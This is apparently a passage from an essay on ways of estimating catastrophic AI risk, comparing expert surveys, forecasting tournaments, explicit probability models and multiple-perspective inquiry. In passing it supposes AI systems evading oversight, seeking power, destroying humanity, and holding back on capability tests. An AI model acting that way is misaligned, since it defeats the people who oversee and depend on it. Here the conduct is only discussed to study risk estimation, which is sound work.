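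Wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the year was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they had first seen example odds of rare events.

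Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached objected to its survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also thought some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and would rather fund people to assess each risk and benefit properly. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the questions included no mechanism for extinction.

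Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. The three versions in the table do not tell respondents to assume that such machines will exist, so Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to them. His doubt about the quality of the answers is harder to answer, because a respondent who types "5" after ten seconds counts as much as one who has studied the matter for years, and Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

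It is unclear which way the sample leans. Critics suspected an alarmist slant because AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns instead that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. She had ignored her own invitation and guessed that busy senior people often do the same.

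More recent polling suggests that researchers have become more worried about the speed of AI progress. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the wording may account for part of the change.

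### Choosing the experts

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees a similar question. Among the 59 respondents who allowed their answers to be published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, five times the figure from AI Impacts, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The summit question covered every cause, not only AI, which would raise the number somewhat, but it also had a deadline, which would lower it. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who was surveyed.

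The audience at a public event at Harvard University was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their average answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5 per cent before the event began. People who attend an event on whether AI will end humanity are presumably more worried than most.

Self-selection affects both the summit figure and the estimates of machine-learning researchers. People go to work on AI safety because they find the arguments for AI risk convincing, so a panel of safety specialists will report high risk whether or not the arguments are sound. Conversely, someone who thought that building advanced AI was likely to kill everyone would have a good reason not to become a machine-learning researcher. The researchers' technical skill may not help them much in judging the risk, since *Why do Experts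 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

Expert consensus cannot settle who counts as an expert, because someone has to decide who is qualified before anyone can count the votes. For the question at hand, that decision can change the answer from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. A wider group of experts could choose the panel, but someone would have to choose that group too.

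### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another approach is to have people with different kinds of expertise argue, then see whose forecasts come true. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk generally. The rest were "superforecasters", people known for very accurate short-range forecasts, mostly in a tournament that US intelligence had funded. Participants worked in teams, mostly under anonymous usernames. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them and read what others had written. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

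This exercise had most of the features of a Delphi study, but the experts and superforecasters did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert ended with a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1 per cent. They disagreed most about AI, with superforecasters putting the chance of extinction from it at 0.38 per cent and AI experts at 3 per cent. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although participants could earn money for persuading others.

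Participants offered several explanations for this. One recalled waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that anyone changes their mind in a comment thread. Some suspected that being in teams had made people stubborn. The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A later adversarial collaboration brought the most and least worried forecasters together for longer discussions.

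By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* shows that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

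Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. On average, experts gave a 24.6 per cent chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. They were most surprised by the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that result an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than was achieved, and the experts were further off.

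The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so many of the errors were independent and cancelled out. But the forecasters also underestimated AI progress as a group, and averaging could not remove that correlated error.

The correlations between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, as they had hoped to. One might still argue that the experts deserve more trust on AI risk in particular, because they were less wrong about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives that argument some support. It describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely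 bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. However, correctly predicting the speed of AI progress does not ensure that a person is right about whether AI will kill anyone.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's newer project avoids some of these weaknesses by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. They write out their reasons and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

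The panel's median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty and disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. For example, the top quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter predicted less than a tenth. As groups, however, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers. Profession seems to matter less to these forecasts than whether someone has chosen to work on AI safety.

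Repeated surveys also give the panellists feedback, which has sometimes been unfavourable. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have played a part.

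Panellists have since raised their expectations slightly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

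The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and here the Institute made agreement itself the guarantor. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. By contrast, the median guest at the AI safety summit expected AGI, under a different definition, by 2033. Questions about future agreement are easy to misreport. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers objected that this was the share of panellists the average expert expected to describe progress as rapid, and the Institute corrected the wording.

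The panel considered catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the experts' forecasts for a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Asking for both numbers is better than asking for one, because two experts with the same overall estimate may disagree about both how fast AI will develop and how dangerous it would be, and only their forecasts about speed can be tested by 2030.

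### When agreement is good evidence

Climate scientists agree that people have caused almost all of the warming since the late nineteenth century, and their agreement is good evidence because it rests on studies that are unlikely to share the same error. Thermometers on land and at sea show the surface warming, and drifting floats show heat building up in the oceans. Satellites and balloons show that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled. Greenhouse gases should produce this pattern, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both layers. A badly placed weather station might exaggerate the warming in a city, but that error could not explain the cooling measured in the stratosphere.

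The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the published temperature records, so he assembled a team to rebuild them from the raw data. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it. Even in climate science, the number of studies makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because many climate models share code and ideas. But someone unaware of the consensus could still reach the same conclusion from the measurements.

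The estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction from AI has no comparable set of measurements behind it. Researchers who give that answer have mostly read the same arguments and watched the same systems improve. The problem is easy to see with language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, and their answer was about 10 per cent. Asking 241 models may add little to asking one, because developers train their models on much the same text, which probably includes news reports of the AI Impacts survey.

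Agreement also means little when people reach it by compromise. If half of a panel thinks a valve should be open and the other half thinks it should be closed, neither view supports leaving it half open. Mitroff and Turoff worried that the judgments that survive a Delphi are often compromises, and that the extreme positions it discards may have been more informative. A median can produce such a compromise without any discussion. On the main AI Impacts question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and the mean was three times the median. A government that plans for the median risk of 5 per cent is therefore using a number that many of the researchers reject.

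Experts also need feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust where the world is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year. Nobody has had that kind of practice at forecasting extinction, and a decade without a catastrophe would fit estimates of 1 per cent and 25 per cent almost equally well.

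## Analytic modelling

In analytic modelling, the inquirer states premises, derives an answer from them and trusts the answer because the derivation is explicit and consistent. The inquirer has to show where a number came from, whereas an expert can put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent without doing so. Anyone who accepts the premises and can follow the steps has to accept the answer, however few people agree with it.

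Mitroff and Turoff's examples of this system are operations research and the World Model. A textbook problem from operations research shows what the system does well. Suppose that a shop sells $D = 800$ bicycles a year at a steady rate, pays $K = £100$ for each delivery whatever its size, and pays $h = £4$ a year to store one bicycle. If the shop orders $Q$ bicycles at a time, it needs $D/Q$ deliveries a year and stores $Q/2$ bicycles on average, so its annual cost is

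$$C(Q) = \frac{KD}{Q} + \frac{hQ}{2}.$$

The derivative is zero at $Q = \sqrt{2KD/h} = 200$ bicycles, where the cost is lowest, at £800. Ordering 400 at a time would cost £1,000, so even doubling the best order raises the cost by only 25%.

The formula doesn't account for new bicycle models that make old stock hard to sell. If the manufacturer releases one every spring, the derivation is still valid, but the shop may end up with bicycles nobody wants. A proof guarantees only that the answer follows from the premises, so somebody has to check the premises in another way.

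### The World Model and its critics

The World Model, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, applied this approach to the whole planet. Its equations linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, and in the standard run growth ended in collapse before 2100. The book also contained calculations simple enough to do by hand. If people use a mineral at a rate of $u$ tonnes a year, and their use grows at a rate $r$, then after $T$ years they have used

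$$\int_0^T u e^{rt}\,dt = \frac{u}{r}\left(e^{rT}-1\right).$$

Let $s$ be the number of years that known reserves would last at today's rate of use. Setting the total equal to the reserves, $us$, gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}.$$

For chromium, the book took $s$ as 420 years and $r$ as 2.6 per cent, so the reserves would last only 95 years. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, a smaller gain than most people would guess. Halving $r$ to 1.3 per cent would make the original reserves last almost as long, 144 years. The result depends heavily on the premise that use keeps growing at the same rate, which is doubtful, because chromium would become more expensive as it ran out and people would look for substitutes.

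In the dispute that Mitroff and Turoff describe, each side appealed to a guarantor that the other did not accept. The economist William Nordhaus, one of the critics who wanted better statistics, complained in 1973 that Forrester had not based the relationships in his version of the model on data.

A group at the University of Sussex criticised the model by rerunning it with different premises. They let technology add to resources and reduce pollution by a small percentage each year, and found that this could put off the collapse. The modellers doubted that technology could keep improving like that forever. This exchange was more productive than the one about statistics, because both sides could see which premise they disagreed about and how much the result depended on it.

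### Choosing a president for Zenith Life

Mitroff and Linstone's example is a business-school case from 1962, which Ing quotes at length. Four men are competing to become president of Zenith Life, a fictional insurance company, and readers have to decide who is best qualified. Mitroff and Linstone gave the case to students and executives for years. Almost all of them listed some qualities of a leader, scored each man from 1 to 10 on each, weighted the scores and chose the man with the highest total.

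Suppose only two candidates and two qualities matter. Candidate A scores 9 on ethics and 5 on past record, and candidate B scores 5 and 8.

| Weights (ethics : record) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 27 + 5 = 32 | 15 + 8 = 23 | A |
| 1 : 3 | 9 + 15 = 24 | 5 + 24 = 29 | B |

Both calculations are correct, but neither shows which weights to use. The arithmetic can still narrow down what the readers have to decide. If ethics counts $w$ times as much as record, A wins when $9w + 5 > 5w + 8$, or $w > 0.75$. With this calculation, two directors who prefer different candidates could find that they agree on every score and differ only on whether ethics matters more than three-quarters as much as record, which they might have missed in hours of arguing about the men.

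Adding up the scores also assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Under the second weighting, a third candidate with 1 on ethics and 10 on record would get 31 points and beat both of the others despite his dishonesty. A board that found this unacceptable could set a minimum score for ethics, but it would not have discovered the need for one by choosing the weights more carefully.

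Mitroff and Linstone object that readers take all this for granted. Readers argue over who has the right model of leadership but rarely doubt that one exists. Hardly anyone builds a second model to see whether it would lead to a different choice. Hardly anyone assumes that each man is the best choice and asks what kind of company he would be best for, either. The case looks simple partly because it doesn't stir strong feelings. When Mitroff and Linstone first asked a class for a model to decide whether to grant an abortion, the students disagreed fiercely about the premises, and afterwards they no longer found Zenith Life straightforward.

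### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to derive AI risk from explicit premises. He considered one danger, that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities | 65% |
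| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This goes on until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, and reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises reached totals from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Readers could trace a disagreement between two reviewers to a particular premise, which the median of a survey does not allow.

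A long chain of stages can also make the overall probability too low. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and gives the example of an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver noted that a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage would give Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages has probably shown that voters like him, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. Carlsmith's probabilities allow for this in principle, since each assumes the earlier premises, but it is hard to imagine that five unlikely things have happened and then judge the sixth.

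### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question round and asked how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. Under alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity, and under oversight people reliably detect and disable any system that would. Cappelen and colleagues treat these stories as layers of safety, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

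$$P(D) = P(\bar T)\times P(\bar C \mid \bar T)\times P(\bar A \mid \bar T, \bar C)\times P(\bar O \mid \bar T, \bar C, \bar A).$$

Here $\bar T$ means that there is no technical plateau, and $\bar C$, $\bar A$ and $\bar O$ mean that the ban, alignment and oversight fail. "Destroyed" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, and the period is a few thousand years. The product is about 6 per cent if each layer has a 0.5 chance of failing, and about 66 per cent if each has a 0.9 chance. Cappelen and colleagues also try some mixed views, giving each layer a chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

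| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that every layer faces a serious difficulty. AI systems may help to improve AI, a ban would require countries to give up a race each wants to win, powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They conclude that strong optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who thinks extremely powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of emerging must give alignment and oversight together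 more than a 75 per cent chance of success to stay below that figure.

The arguments against strong optimism are good, but they do not establish a minimum risk of 5 per cent. A person who gives every layer a 53 per cent chance of success, barely more than the moderate optimist does, gets a risk below 5 per cent. At 60 per cent, the risk is 2.6 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues do not describe any of the difficulties precisely enough to distinguish a 50 per cent chance of success from a 60 per cent chance.

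### Layers that fail together

The formula is correct even if the layers are connected, provided that each probability assumes the earlier layers have failed. But people may find it easier to judge each layer separately and multiply the results, which can make the answer badly wrong.

Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance of a reckless race between AI companies. With a race, each layer has a 0.9 chance of failing, and without one, 0.1. Someone who looks at any single layer will correctly say that it has a 0.5 chance of failing, and multiplying four of those gives 6.25 per cent. But the true probability that all four fail is

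$$0.5\times 0.9^4 + 0.5\times 0.1^4 \approx 0.328,$$

or about 33 per cent, more than five times as high. To get this from the formula, a person would have to enter 0.5 for the first layer and then 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, because each failure makes it more likely that there is a race. Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge that those to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI system in conflict with humanity would be harder to control as well as badly aligned.

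Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, makes a similar point about oversight. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, but this kind of oversight fails if alignment has failed. Grossi starts with a 50 per cent chance that oversight succeeds, attributes half of that chance to methods that need aligned AI, and removes that half. This raises oversight's chance of failing to 75 per cent, and the total from 6.25 to 9.375 per cent. If a third of the methods also depend on a successful ban, the total is 10.4 per cent.

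These numbers are unreliable. Grossi assumes that aligned AI would guarantee oversight, and alignment has a 50 per cent chance, so oversight by aligned AI must have at least a 50 per cent chance. Splitting the probability of oversight in half gives oversight by aligned AI only 25 per cent. The equal split also relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to options one cannot tell apart and which Grossi admits is controversial. Still, the direction of the change is right, since oversight should look less promising once alignment has failed.

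Grossi also objects that there may be survival stories nobody has thought of, which could greatly lower the estimated risk. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for them. Giving this layer a 50 per cent chance halves the risk to about 3.1 per cent. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk falls to 0.39 per cent. Nobody can say which figure is nearer the truth, because nobody knows what the missing stories are or how they would affect the other layers. Grossi concludes that any estimate depends on an assumption about the unknown stories.

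Trying to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a ban that deprives AI research of money but only delays powerful AI, which then arrives when the methods for controlling it are out of date. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so no disaster shocks governments into a ban. Ten years later, a stronger system evades the technology and destroys humanity. Four fixed probabilities cannot represent either story, because what people do about one layer changes the odds for the next.

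### From hacking tests to a risk figure

Models of smaller and more familiar dangers can use more data. AI companies commonly test what a system can do and add safeguards once it passes a certain level. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that the scores from these tests are inputs to a risk model and do not measure the likelihood or severity of harm. SaferAI, the research organisation where most of them work, published two further papers in December 2025 that attempt to estimate both. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

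The modellers begin by choosing scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past and likely to change with AI. They then split the risk in each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{loss per success}.$$

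An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps. If attackers can try two independent methods of completing a step, with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the step succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. For example, two methods that each work half the time give a 75 per cent chance of completing the step.

Next comes a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. One scenario involves gangs of about ten people who break into small companies through flaws in their public web software, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues start with 700 partners of the main ransomware operations and assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right kind. They keep the 40 per cent that attack companies of this size, the 40 per cent of those that both steal and encrypt, and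 the 29 per cent of those that get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs. Each makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

$$10\times 200\times 0.064\times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}.$$

To include AI, the modellers measure its abilities with two sets of hacking tests. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each set. Then they ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve every task up to a certain one but nothing harder, and to estimate each factor if attackers had that system. For the ransomware scenario, nine security specialists did this in a two-round Delphi, which required 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues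 had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists.

The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, and a computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. After many thousands of draws, the results show how likely each level of loss is.

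The simulation matters because multiplying best guesses can give a misleading total. In the baseline, the number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40 and the number of attempts from 75 to 500. Murray and colleagues estimate the mean of such a lopsided quantity as $(a+4m+b)/6$, where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the limits. If these endpoints were hard limits, the means would be 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts, and the expected loss would be about $158 million a year instead of $102 million.

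In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The size of the increase is very uncertain. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Errors found and pathways missed

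Because the calculations in these models are explicit, other people can find mistakes in them. Cappelen and colleagues consider a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success, and report a risk of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent, since $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$. They seem to have raised 0.75 to the fifth power instead of the fourth.

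The ransomware baseline contains a more important slip. One of the three estimates behind the figure of 200 attempts starts from past successes. Each gang member seems to have had three or four a year, so if about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, a ten-person gang must make about 350. But the model's own success rate is 6.4 per cent, which would imply about 550 attempts, above the top of the stated range. A panel of experts could easily make the same mistake, and readers who saw only the panel's median could not detect it.

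Murray and colleagues traced a strange result in the same way. Their models implied that AI would reduce the losses from espionage by the most skilled state hackers, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder them. It also tended to replace the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which removed the rare large losses and lowered the average. In another check, the researchers sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, though it was only one reviewer.

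An explicit model also shows where better data would help most. In the ransomware baseline, the upper estimate for the number of gangs is 40 times the lower one, while the upper estimate for attempts is about 7 times the lower. Since the loss is proportional to both, finding out how many gangs there are would narrow the loss estimate more.

A missing pathway is harder to notice than a wrong number. Murray and colleagues say that modellers normally include a term for unmodelled routes to harm, but they set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also leave out how defenders would respond to AI, and they favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past, so the total would not include a completely new kind. They assume that the number of attackers does not depend on the success rate, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. And if AI systems did worse on the tests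 than they could, because the testers had not tried hard enough or the systems held back, all the models would underestimate the risk.

The numbers can also look more exact than they are. The "cultural plateau fan" arrives at 47.88 per cent from four guesses that Cappelen and colleagues made up as an illustration. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system has to meet. They think AI needs such requirements too, but that today's systems are too opaque for firm guarantees.

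Modellers can also choose premises that lead to the answer they expected, without making any error in the derivation. For example, they could count oversight as one layer of protection or as separate layers for testing, monitoring and shutting down. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, four layers give a risk of 6 per cent and seven give less than 1 per cent. This need not be dishonest, because people tend to check their premises when the answer surprises them and stop when it looks about right.

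Comparing a model with outside evidence is the best protection against this. Murray and colleagues calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in their baseline, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. One estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. They also predict that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data, enough for security companies to notice. If that does not happen, they will have to revise the model. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction in this way, so readers can test Carlsmith's 5 per cent only by examining his premises one at a time.

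## Multiple perspectives

In the multiple perspectives system, the inquirer builds at least two models, each with its own data, and compares the results. The comparison is meant to reveal what a modeller left out, which a reader can miss even after checking every premise of a model. In Linstone and Turoff's book, Mitroff and Turoff add that the models should complement each other, since two directly opposed models would make the inquiry a dialectical debate.

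Suppose a town opens a bus route and few people use it. An economist assumes that people choose the cheapest and quickest way to travel, so she collects fares, journey times and petrol prices, and concludes that the fare is too high. A criminologist assumes that people avoid places where they feel unsafe, so he maps the street lights, asks residents which stops they would use after dark, and concludes that the stops need lighting. The economist collected no data on lighting, so no further analysis of her data would have led her to the second explanation. Once the town has both explanations, it can test them by selling cheap tickets for a week. The buses should fill at all hours if the fare is the main obstacle, but mostly in daylight if fear is.

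### Why data depend on theory

The argument for this system is that nobody can record everything, so an observer needs some idea of what matters before choosing what to record. The data then contain little about anything the observer thought irrelevant, so a model can fit the data well and still leave out something important.

Mitroff and Turoff want every term in a model to correspond to something observable, and every observation to have a theory that explains why it was made. They complain that statisticians often analyse data using one theory when somebody else collected it using another. For example, a statistician may treat police figures as a count of all crimes, when they include only those that victims reported and officers chose to record. If a campaign encourages more victims to come forward, the rise in reports will then look like a rise in crime.

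People can sometimes discover that a model omits something by using only that model and its data, so the argument goes too far if it means they never can. In the 1840s, astronomers had only Newton's theory of planetary motion, and Uranus did not move as the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, but the planet he predicted does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. In both cases, astronomers could tell from Newton's theory and their data that something was missing, but with Mercury they could not tell what it was.

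The argument also does not establish that more models help. It shows that one model may mislead, and a second may mislead in the same way. Suppose that each model has a probability $q$ of omitting some important factor. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all $n$ models omit it is

$$P(\text{all omit it}) = q^n.$$

If each model has a 40 per cent chance of omitting a factor ($q = 0.4$), the chance that all of them omit it is 16 per cent for two independent models and about 1 per cent for five. But if the second modeller had the same training as the first and overlooks nine-tenths of what the first overlooks, the chance that both omit the factor is 36 per cent, only slightly below the 40 per cent for one model. Extra models also bring in false causes. If each has a 20 per cent chance of including one, five independent models have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one.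 More models help when they differ from each other and when somebody can tell the real causes from the false ones.

Mitroff and Turoff's guarantor includes both the fit between each model and its data and the "deeper insight" and "greater confidence" that a decision-maker feels after seeing many views of the problem. That feeling is a poor guarantor. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a case history in four parts and asked the same multiple-choice questions about the patient after each part. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, while accuracy rose from 26 to 28 per cent.

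Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) provides better evidence, covering about 280 experts and tens of thousands of forecasts. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea, though simple statistical rules beat both groups. Tetlock did not assign people a way of thinking, so the more accurate experts may have differed in other ways too.

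Churchman wanted several views for a different reason. In the draft chapter *Hegelian Inquiring System*, Churchman (1966) argues that an observation becomes objective only when other observers can examine how the observer made it. Even for a property as simple as "green", he says, agreement is only a convention if nobody checks how people reached it. On this account, the economist and the criminologist gain little by giving the town two separate reports. They have to read each other's report and ask how the other got the data.

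### Linstone's three perspectives

Linstone worked in industry from 1947 to 1970, where he saw that senior executives did not make decisions as systems analysts expected. He also drew on Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis in several ways. Linstone developed three perspectives from this experience and Allison's book, which he calls technical, organisational and personal in *Multiple Perspectives* (Linstone, 1989). His main example is an executive deciding whether to enter a new line of business.

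| Perspective | What the inquirer looks for | What counts as evidence | The executive's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The best solution to a defined problem | Data, models and calculations | A cost-benefit analysis by the technical staff |
| Organisational | What the groups involved will accept and carry out | Agreement, argument and bargaining between groups | Talks with department heads, to find out who would support or oppose the plan |
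| Personal | What particular people want, fear and believe | Intuition and experience | A round of golf with a friend who runs another company, and the executive's own hunches |

Suppose that the analysis predicts a good profit, but the head of sales says that her staff have no time for another product, and the friend remembers losing his best engineer because of a similar venture. Both are challenging the analysts' assumptions and have found no mistake in the arithmetic. The analysts had assumed that somebody would sell the product and that the key people would stay, and they had no reason to write either assumption down.

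Linstone recommends interviews for the organisational and personal perspectives, because people reveal a lot in asides and in what they avoid saying. He edited the standard book on Delphi but thinks that neither a Delphi study nor a structured questionnaire can replace these conversations. He also warns that an engineer, an economist and a computer analyst do not make a balanced team, because all three are comfortable with the technical perspective and are likely to spend 90 per cent of their time on it. He would prefer an engineer, a lawyer and a businessman.

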